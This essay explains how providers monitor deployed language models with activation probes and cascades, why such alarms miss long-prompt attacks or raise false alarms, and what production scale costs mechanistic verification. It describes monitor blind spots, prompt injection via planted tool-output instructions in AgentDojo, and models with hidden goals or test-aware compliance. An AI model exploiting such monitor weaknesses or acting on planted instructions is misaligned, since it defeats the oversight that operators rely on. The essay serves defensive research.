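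Labels are also easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No such complete set of inputs exists for "do not reveal the account number". A neuron with that label could be responding to any mention of banking, and to find out, a researcher would have to intervene on it using prompts that separate the two readings.

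## Monitors that read activations in deployed systems

A company can use a model's activations without explaining what each neuron does. Google and Anthropic both run probes that check conversations with their models for misuse. Probes are the only method from interpretability research known to work on live traffic.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them, and both groups' questions resemble those of ordinary programmers. The team's findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

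### One score for a million tokens

The probe takes one activation vector for each token of the prompt, from a layer in the middle of Gemini, and has to reduce them all to a single score. The simplest design multiplies each vector xⱼ by the same learned weights w and averages the results over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ

If the score is above a threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model answer.

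Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. At that length, averaging a monitor's scores across tokens fails to detect a short harmful request. Suppose the request is 50 tokens long and scores 10 on each token, while all other text scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get.

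An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the harmful ones. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful request receives over 99 per cent of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 1 per cent in the long one.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, because the highest-scoring token still scores 10 however much text surrounds it. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, has several heads, each with its own weights, and adds up the highest token score from each. But a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a harmless prompt of a million tokens would set off the alarm 63 per cent of the time. One MultiMax variant caught every long attack in the tests but also flagged 82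 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

As a compromise, the researchers chose a design that computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the score. Text outside that window can't dilute the score, and a single odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
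|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention-weighted average, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Highest token (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The first two designs missed only 14 and 10 per cent of short attacks, so tests on short prompts would not have revealed their poor performance on long ones. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at taking maximums.

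The error in the last column weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all users are harmless. A monitor with an error of 2.64 per cent can therefore still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Passing doubtful prompts to a language model

A probe needs less than one ten-thousandth of the computation that a language model needs to classify the prompt, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) show how such a ratio arises in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic. A linear probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly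 21,000 times as many.

Kramár and colleagues write in one caption that they outperform language models at this cost. Their results don't quite support that for the selected probe alone, which has a higher error than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and beats only the smaller Flash Lite.

A cascade combines the probe with the language model. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper one, and it passes anything in between to the language model. When the cascade passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash also had a lower measured error than Flash.

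The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers compared different thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best threshold look better than it is. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one setting.

### Detecting misuse without explaining the reply

The Gemini probes read only the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they can't show that a reply complies with a rule, let alone that the rule governs the reply. If the system then blocks the request, it enforces compliance from outside the model, as constrained decoding does.

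The alarm would work even if the model did not use the information the probe reads, so the alarm is not evidence that an instruction caused a refusal.

### Reading a reply as the model writes it

Cunningham and colleagues built a probe that monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe uses activations from all layers and updates a running average of its score after each token of the reply.

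Such a probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position in proportion to the exponential of its score. A position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. The same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, where one flag would be enough to cut off the reply.

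If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange. This classifier is Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, with additional training for the task. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the second classifier at 45 per cent.

Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system classifies live traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on all the traffic.

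The 0.05 per cent rate is well below the 0.38 per cent of queries that an earlier published system refused, but a newer cascade without a probe flagged only 0.036 per cent. This suggests that the probe mainly saved money and did not reduce refusals. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many of the 500 flagged exchanges were harmful, or how many harmful ones the system missed.

Anthropic has extended the approach to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes that monitor Claude's internal activity while it generates responses. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic introduced six new probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6 and might also block malicious traffic in real time. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the cyber section of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes probes that monitor three categories of use and the restriction of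 access to vetted partners.

Probes can fail when people deliberately try to get past them, and Kramár and colleagues consider that problem far from solved.

### An alarm that ranks well and catches nothing

Most studies of probes report AUROC, which measures only how well a probe ranks cases. An operator needs a threshold that catches unsafe cases without too many false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audited four sets of tests to see whether good rankings led to usable alarms.

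AgentDojo is a test environment for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some of the text the tools return contains a planted instruction that the user never gave. Gao ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each case. After the agent received the planted instruction, and before it took its next step, a monitor predicted from the agent's activations whether the agent would carry out that instruction.

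Gao chose the threshold on 100 other cases, aiming for false alarms in at most 5 per cent of safe cases, and applied it unchanged to the test cases. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the agent's whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the chosen threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instruction at least once.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every unsafe case when false alarms must be rare. Suppose that out of 100 safe cases, 92 score lower than every unsafe case and eight score higher than every unsafe case. A random unsafe case then outranks a random safe one 92 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But to limit false alarms to five in 100 safe cases, the threshold has to lie among the eight high scores, so no unsafe case reaches it.

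In the audit itself, the threshold was also stricter than necessary, because the monitor raised no false alarms on the test cases either. At the threshold meant for 10 per cent false alarms, it still raised none and caught four of the 38 unsafe cases. This monitor was not the study's main one, and its AUROC is for single attempts, while its detection rate is for cases with up to ten attempts. Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases before the test and therefore labels the evidence insufficient. Two more cases would have made little difference, though, because the monitor caught none of the 38 at the stricter threshold, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that detection rate reaches only about 9 per cent.

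The main monitor, which read the activations at the last token, instead raised too many false alarms. At the 10 per cent threshold it caught 20 of the 38 unsafe cases but raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7 per cent. Adding text-based predictions to the activations increased the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent. Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2 per cent of the time if the test cases came from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold. The two sets of cases must therefore have differed, although both came from the same environment and the same agent.

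In two tests by Gao, adding activations to a text-based monitor substantially raised the share of cases caught at the 5 per cent threshold. The share rose from 38 to 64 per cent for recognising high-stakes prompts, and from 61 to 72 per cent for predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. Both results fall short of the 80 per cent minimum that Gao had set, but Gao doesn't conclude that monitors of this kind generally fail.

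Choosing monitors by AUROC can lead to a worse alarm. In an exploratory version of the refusal test, Gao trained a monitor for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 per cent threshold it caught 81 per cent of refusals instead of 78, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5 per cent threshold made detection much worse, so the method does not always help.

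### Ten opportunities for a false alarm

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether one counts messages or conversations. Suppose a monitor checks every message that a customer sends to the bank's assistant and has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of ten messages is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401

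An alarm that seemed tolerable would thus interrupt 40 per cent of innocent customers. For 20 messages, the figure is 64 per cent.

False alarms may well not be independent. At this rate per message, the share of conversations with a false alarm could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if the same few customers set off the monitor with every message, to 50 per cent, if no conversation has more than one false alarm. Testing more single messages won't narrow this range, so the bank has to test whole conversations.

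It also has to test enough of them to set a reliable threshold. Suppose the bank collects m independent safe conversations, records the monitor's highest score in each, and uses the highest of all these scores as its threshold. The danger is that all m happen to score low, so that the threshold ends up too low and more than a share α of future safe conversations exceed it. The probability of this is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it below δ, the bank needs

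m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is no more than 5 per cent requires at least 59 safe conversations. With fewer, no threshold qualifies. Gao's test of an agent using a web browser had only 23 independent safe cases for this purpose, too few even for a 10 per cent rate, which requires 29. Although the monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, the only policy that Gao's rules allowed was never to raise an alarm, which avoids false alarms but also detects nothing.

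Certifying a rate of 0.05 per cent, the share that Anthropic's system flagged, would take 5,990 safe cases by the same formula. A large company can easily collect that many, if it can establish that they are safe and independent. The certificate applies only while new traffic resembles the sample, and it doesn't show how many unsafe cases the alarm will catch. Measuring that requires unsafe cases, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

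### No more information than the input

It might seem that activations could reveal something about a model's next action that isn't in the text at all. Gao gives a short argument against this. Let O be everything the model has received up to a certain point, A its activations at that point, and Y what it does next. For fixed weights, the input determines the activations, so A = f(O) and

I(Y; A | O) = 0

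The conditional mutual information I(A; Y | O) measures how much the activations A would improve a prediction of Y for someone who already knows the input O. It is zero because A = f(O), so anyone who knows O and f can compute A. Any alarm rule h that uses activations is therefore also a rule on the input, h(f(O)).

This is correct, but it doesn't limit how much a *practical* text classifier might miss, because the classifier may have to reproduce much of the model's computation to apply the rule h(f(O)). Similarly, the expression 34 × 27 contains all the information in the answer 918, but a reader still has to do the multiplication. Gao accepts that a probe may beat a text classifier when data or computing power is limited. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between their probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers, and that combining the probe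 with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

The argument also assumes that O is complete. If the probe has access to a model that was given the company's confidential instructions, and the text classifier receives only the customer's messages, the probe may well have more information. A fair comparison would give the text classifier the instructions too.

The argument covers only observation, which is the more important restriction for mechanistic verification. When a researcher patches in activations from another run, the input no longer determines them, so an intervention can provide evidence that a monitor cannot.

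### Is a reliable alarm enough?

Barez and colleagues describe two views of how much understanding safety requires. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability, among them Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Gemini paper, think researchers can make models much safer without fully explaining them. They pick tasks on which they can measure progress with today's models and use whatever method works, even if it doesn't use the model's internals. In one such exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it, which let them compare the teams' techniques. By this standard, a probe succeeds if it catches enough misuse at an acceptable cost.

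Supporters of ambitious interpretability want a complete account of how a model computes its outputs. They argue that a partial account can't guarantee the safety of future models, because dangerous behaviour may come from the unexplained part. Barez and colleagues rate this approach as more robust to deception than the pragmatic approach but far harder to scale. Current tools explain far less of a model than it would require.

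Which view is more convincing depends a good deal on the rule. A bank can keep its assistant from revealing an account number by comparing each reply with the number on file and blocking any match, which requires neither a probe nor a mechanistic explanation. For "no medical advice", a probe backed by a language model may be the best alarm the company can afford. The pragmatic view seems right for rules like these because people can recognise most violations when they see them, so the company can collect examples and measure how many its alarm misses.

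The case for monitors that read activations is less convincing when nobody can collect examples of the failure, for example when a model follows a rule only because it has detected that it is being tested.

Measured error rates may also stop applying when conditions change, as they did when the AgentDojo thresholds produced almost twice the intended share of false alarms. Knowing how a monitor works can sometimes reveal such a limit in advance. The simplest Gemini probe averages its scores over all tokens, so anyone who knew this could have predicted, without testing it, that it would miss a short request in a very long prompt. That prediction concerns a probe with one set of weights. Ambitious interpretability is meant to allow similar predictions about language models, but nobody can yet make one about the model that the probe monitors.

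## What production scale adds: whole replies, rare failures, cost and changing models

Mechanistic verification needs far more computation per reply than a probe does. Its methods come from experiments in which researchers chose the prompts, kept the model fixed and usually studied one token at a time. In production, a provider serves long replies to prompts it did not choose, and it serves so many that very rare failures happen every day. It also often replaces its models within months.

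### Compliance inherited from earlier words

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, so a reply of 300 tokens needs 300 graphs. Putting them together is harder than drawing them, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. Suppose an English-speaking customer writes to the shop's assistant, which has an instruction to answer in French, and the reply begins "Bonjour, votre train". An attribution method might divide the credit for each word like this:

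| Word written | Instruction | Customer's question | "Bonjour" | "votre" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonjour | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| votre | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | |
| train | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The instruction directly accounts for only 0.02 of "train". But it also accounts for 0.80 of "Bonjour" and, directly or through "Bonjour", 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.66 of "votre". Its total share in "train" is therefore 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.66, or about 0.44.

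Many attribution methods would report only the 0.02, because they discard any credit given to the model's own words. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) openly discards this credit and leaves the model's own words to future work. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, instead pass the credit back to the prompt. They add up the influence along all paths between tokens or sentences, as Ameisen and colleagues do for features. To test the result, they deleted prompt sentences in order of credit and measured how quickly the original reply became improbable. On models with three to eight billion parameters, including the indirect influence improved the scores in all 80 comparisons, by an average of 11 per cent for two datasets and 16 per cent for the third.

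The method sets negative influences to zero to keep the calculation stable. In the example, the customer's English probably makes "Bonjour" less likely, so the graph would omit the conflict that shows the instruction is having an effect. Walker and Ewetz also present the graph as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation.

The model's own words receive a lot of credit even in very short replies. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this on 120 factual questions with answers of at most 16 tokens. The words already generated received 29 per cent of the credit, the question 25 per cent, and the system prompt, where a company would write its instructions, 10 per cent. The rest went to formatting tokens. These figures explain the next token given everything before it, but a company usually wants to know how its instruction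 affected the whole reply. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the prompt hardly mattered.

Even a correct total does not show whether the model is still following the instruction or only continuing in the language it started in. In the example, nearly all of the instruction's influence on "train" passes through two French words, and those words might have had the same effect if the customer had typed them. An experimenter could test this by keeping "Bonjour, votre" and replacing the instruction with one to answer in German before the model writes the next word. If the reply continues in French, the instruction governed the opening and the rest followed from the text. The reverse test, a German opening under an instruction to answer in French, would show whether the model ever switches back to French.

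Copying is harmless as long as it preserves compliance, and some constraints require the model to use its earlier text. To write exactly three paragraphs, for example, a model has to keep track of the paragraphs it has written. Other constraints, such as "Do not reveal the account number", can be broken by any new sentence, so a verifier has to check the whole reply. Some tools follow influence through generated text, but *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes one of them, FlashTrace, as doing so for a limited number of steps.

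Small errors also add up over a long reply. If an explanation were right about each token 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all the tokens in a 300-token reply only 74 per cent of the time. Independence is a doubtful assumption, however. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, studies the errors that models make as they generate text. In that theory, the accumulated error has an upper limit when each token depends mostly on nearby ones, as in code, and a lower limit when dependencies run through the whole text, as in free-form writing. Errors in explanations might well follow the same pattern, but nobody seems to have measured this.

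### One failure in a million

If a provider serves a billion replies a day, a failure that occurs once in a million replies happens about 1,000 times a day. A laboratory test on a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss it.

If n independent tests for a rare failure find none, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is at most about 3/n. The same formula gives the number of safe conversations needed to test a monitor.

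| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A single failure raises the last requirement from 3 billion tests to about 4.7 billion.

The target is realistic for a rule that code can check, such as one against printing a known account number, because three billion tests are only three days of this provider's traffic. It is much harder to meet for a vague rule. If the judge wrongly reports a violation once in 10,000 replies, three billion tests produce 300,000 false reports, and someone has to examine them all before the provider can claim a clean result.

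The tests also have to be independent and resemble real traffic. Three billion prompts made from 1,000 templates may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent tests, because prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, and a prompt that ordinary customers would type once in a billion messages can become common in an afternoon if someone publishes it.

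All of this concerns whether replies comply with a constraint. Showing with the same confidence that the constraint *governs* them would require each test to be a swap inside the model. Understanding the mechanism might make so many tests unnecessary. Researchers have pursued this with the compact proofs and the estimates of rare outputs, but so far only on small models.

### The price of causal tests

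Swaps and ablations require extra runs of the model. If researchers suspect that 100 components carry a constraint, removing each one separately takes 100 runs per reply. Because one component can back up another, they may also want to remove pairs, which takes another 4,950 runs. Removing groups of three would take 161,700 more.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) made 154,345 patches in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. This took 10.3 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or about a quarter of a second per patch. At this speed, 100 patches for each of a billion replies a day would keep about 280,000 such GPUs busy, and each patch would cover only one next token. Better software would reduce the number of GPUs, probably by a lot, but production models are also much larger than Gemma 2 2B.

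A single well-chosen swap takes far less compute. Making one in each of three billion replies would take about 23 GPU-years at the same speed, which a large company could afford. The high cost comes from not knowing which components to swap, so good explanations would also save money.

A provider could instead examine a random sample in depth. Testing every component and every pair of components on 10,000 replies a day would take 50.5 million runs, about 5 per cent of the number the provider already makes to serve customers. If every result were clean, the provider could conclude from a day's sample only that the failure rate was no higher than 3 in 10,000. A year of clean samples would lower that limit to slightly less than one in a million, provided the model stayed the same all year.

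The compute needed also depends on how each intervention's effect is measured. Scoring the original reply again shows how much less likely it has become, and this is quick because the model can process all the reply's tokens in parallel. Finding out what the model would have written instead takes longer, because it has to generate a new reply one token at a time. Nguyen treats these as two different questions, and the definition of governing requires an answer to the second.

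Training the tracing tool also takes compute. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters. The transcoder had 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, and training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. Compression reduced the recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to about four.

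That is cheap, but the tool grows much faster than the model. Each feature can write to its own layer and all later ones, so with F features per layer, L layers and vectors of d numbers, the features' outputs alone need

F · d · L(L + 1)/2

parameters. For Llama 3.2 1B this comes to 65,536 × 2,048 × 136, or about 18 billion, many times the size of the model that the tool is meant to explain. For a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, roughly the shape of a 70-billion-parameter model, it is 1.7 trillion, about 95 times as many.

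If training compute grew in proportion, it would be about 13,000 GPU-hours. This rough guess could easily be too low, since a larger model also needs more features and more text. Draye and colleagues note that laboratories such as Anthropic do not release their training software, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what tracing a production model costs. A company that can train a large language model can presumably pay for a tool of this size once, but paying again after every update could be harder, particularly if many updates make the old tool unreliable.

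### Tools built for an earlier version

Friedman and Song tested how well a tracing tool works after a very small change to the model. In one example, they edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then traced the edited model with a transcoder trained on the original. They evaluated the trace by its replacement score, the share of the output's inputs that a graph can trace back to the prompt rather than to an error node.

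Across 20 such edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model, the median drop in score was about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, including reworded ones. The score hardly changed on prompts about related facts that the edit did not concern. With ten edits in one model, the typical score on prompts about the edited facts fell further, from 0.47 to 0.36.

This pattern can mislead a verifier. Suppose a bank changes how its assistant handles account numbers, then checks the old tracing tool on a sample of ordinary conversations. The tool would seem to work as well as before, even though it had become unreliable on the behaviour the bank had changed.

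Further training of the transcoder on the edited model did not restore the score. This is limited evidence against retraining, because the researchers used general Wikipedia text and stopped after only 100 steps, when the transcoder handled such text as well as it had before the edit. Training on text about the edited fact might work better, but a company would first have to know what had changed, which it often won't after ordinary fine-tuning.

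Probes seem to work much better after a model changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have learned only to predict text. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of a stronger one. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on held-out types of prompt from the set used for training, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of 2,474 prompts.

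Geometry explains part of this. If a direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a fixed probe still captures cos θ of the distance between the two groups. For 30 degrees that is 87 per cent, which is usually enough to separate them. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, more than expected from the rotation alone.

The probes may also transfer well because they partly respond to alarming words, which are the same for every model. They wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of one group of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so these results alone don't show that an operator could keep the old threshold.

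The two studies are compatible. A probe keeps working as long as a boundary still separates harmful from harmless prompts, whereas a tracing tool has to reproduce the computation that produces the answer. Friedman and Song also traced a behaviour they had changed, while Tsatsos looked for a distinction that successor models could be expected to keep.

Sparse dictionaries of features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, give mixed results when reused on another version of a model. In the earlier work that Tsatsos reviews, a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral 7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, but the same approach reconstructed activations poorly for the first-generation Gemma 2B. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports good transfer at every layer tested except the deepest in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text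 in stages. Other work that Tsatsos cites finds that the mechanism of refusal depends on how developers train a model after its initial training, and that some training methods produce a distinct mechanism. If so, an explanation of why the bank's assistant withholds a number may need rechecking after each round of such training.

Even a compressed copy of the same model can need a new check. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1 per cent of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained. After half the weights were pruned, the figure was 2.4 per cent with one pruning method and 7.7 per cent with another. These losses are modest, but they are averages over all text and could hide a larger loss on one behaviour, as results on general text did in the experiment with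 edited facts.

### The same prompt, 80 different replies

A verifier with the right weights may still be unable to reproduce a customer's reply. Recording the sampling noise makes the reply reproducible only if the arithmetic is also identical, and in production it often isn't.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which produces 0, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 produces 0.1. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the software adds numbers. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it may differ.

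The hardware itself is not random: in a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. But when the company's researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, they got 80 different replies, which agreed for the first 102 tokens. According to a summary with the same title on OpenAI's community forum, all 1,000 replies were the same after the researchers rewrote the main operations so that batch size no longer affected the results. This slowed the computation by an amount the summary describes as tolerable. Variation between replies looks like the most solvable obstacle at production scale, but the provider has to make the change before it serves the reply.

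Reduced precision is a more lasting difference. To save memory, providers can store each weight in four or eight bits instead of 16, and four bits allow only 16 different values. Researchers do the same when a model is too large for their hardware, as Tsatsos did with the 32-billion-parameter models. A circuit found in a 16-bit copy may well work the same way in a 4-bit one, but a verifier would have to test the circuit at the precision customers get.

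Many large models also use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them. This routing causes problems for gradient-based methods. Integrated Gradients, for example, gradually changes the input from blank to the real prompt and adds up the slope of the output along the way. The total should equal the overall change in the output.

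Suppose a router uses an expert that outputs 0 during the first half of this path and one that outputs 1 during the second half. The output rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The method therefore gives the input no credit for the change.

Nguyen measured this effect in OLMoE, a model with seven billion parameters, about one billion of which are active for any token. With 200 steps along the path, the credits missed the true change in output by a median of 47 per cent. When he kept the experts chosen for the real prompt throughout the path, the gap fell to 17 per cent. Even with the larger gap, the credits ranked input tokens better than chance for most of the outputs tested.

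Holding the choice of experts fixed, much like holding attention fixed in an attribution graph, makes the calculation better behaved but leaves out what determined that choice. If an instruction works partly by sending tokens to different experts, the corrected calculation will omit that part of its effect.

### Causes outside the model

Agents extend the chain of causes beyond a single reply. An agent may search a database, write itself a note about the result and use that note 40 steps later. *Tokengeist* (2026) observes that existing tools for tracing long inputs treat everything the model has read as one flat text and explain a single output. In an agent's run, much of that text comes from the model's own earlier steps, so an investigator has to reconstruct how each piece got there.

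The losses compound with each step. If an investigator can trace 90 per cent of the influence on each step to the step before, they can trace only about 12 per cent of the influence on the twentieth step back to the start. A long enough run will also fill even Gemini's million-token context window. The software then has to shorten or summarise the early instructions, so the agent may be following a summary of a rule instead of the rule itself.

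Some causes of a model's output have no activations to examine. For example, if a database returns a customer's record without the account number, the database's access rules explain why the bank's assistant doesn't reveal that number. The investigator needs the database's logs as well as the model's weights, and possibly the logs of every other system the assistant has used.

Swap experiments become harder too. An investigator can repeat a run by playing back the recorded results of each search and database query, but if changing an internal variable makes the agent send a different query, there is no recorded result for it. The real database may return newer data, and an agent running outside a test environment could send a real email or move real money. The investigator therefore needs to simulate everything the agent can reach, and the result of the swap is only as reliable as that simulation.
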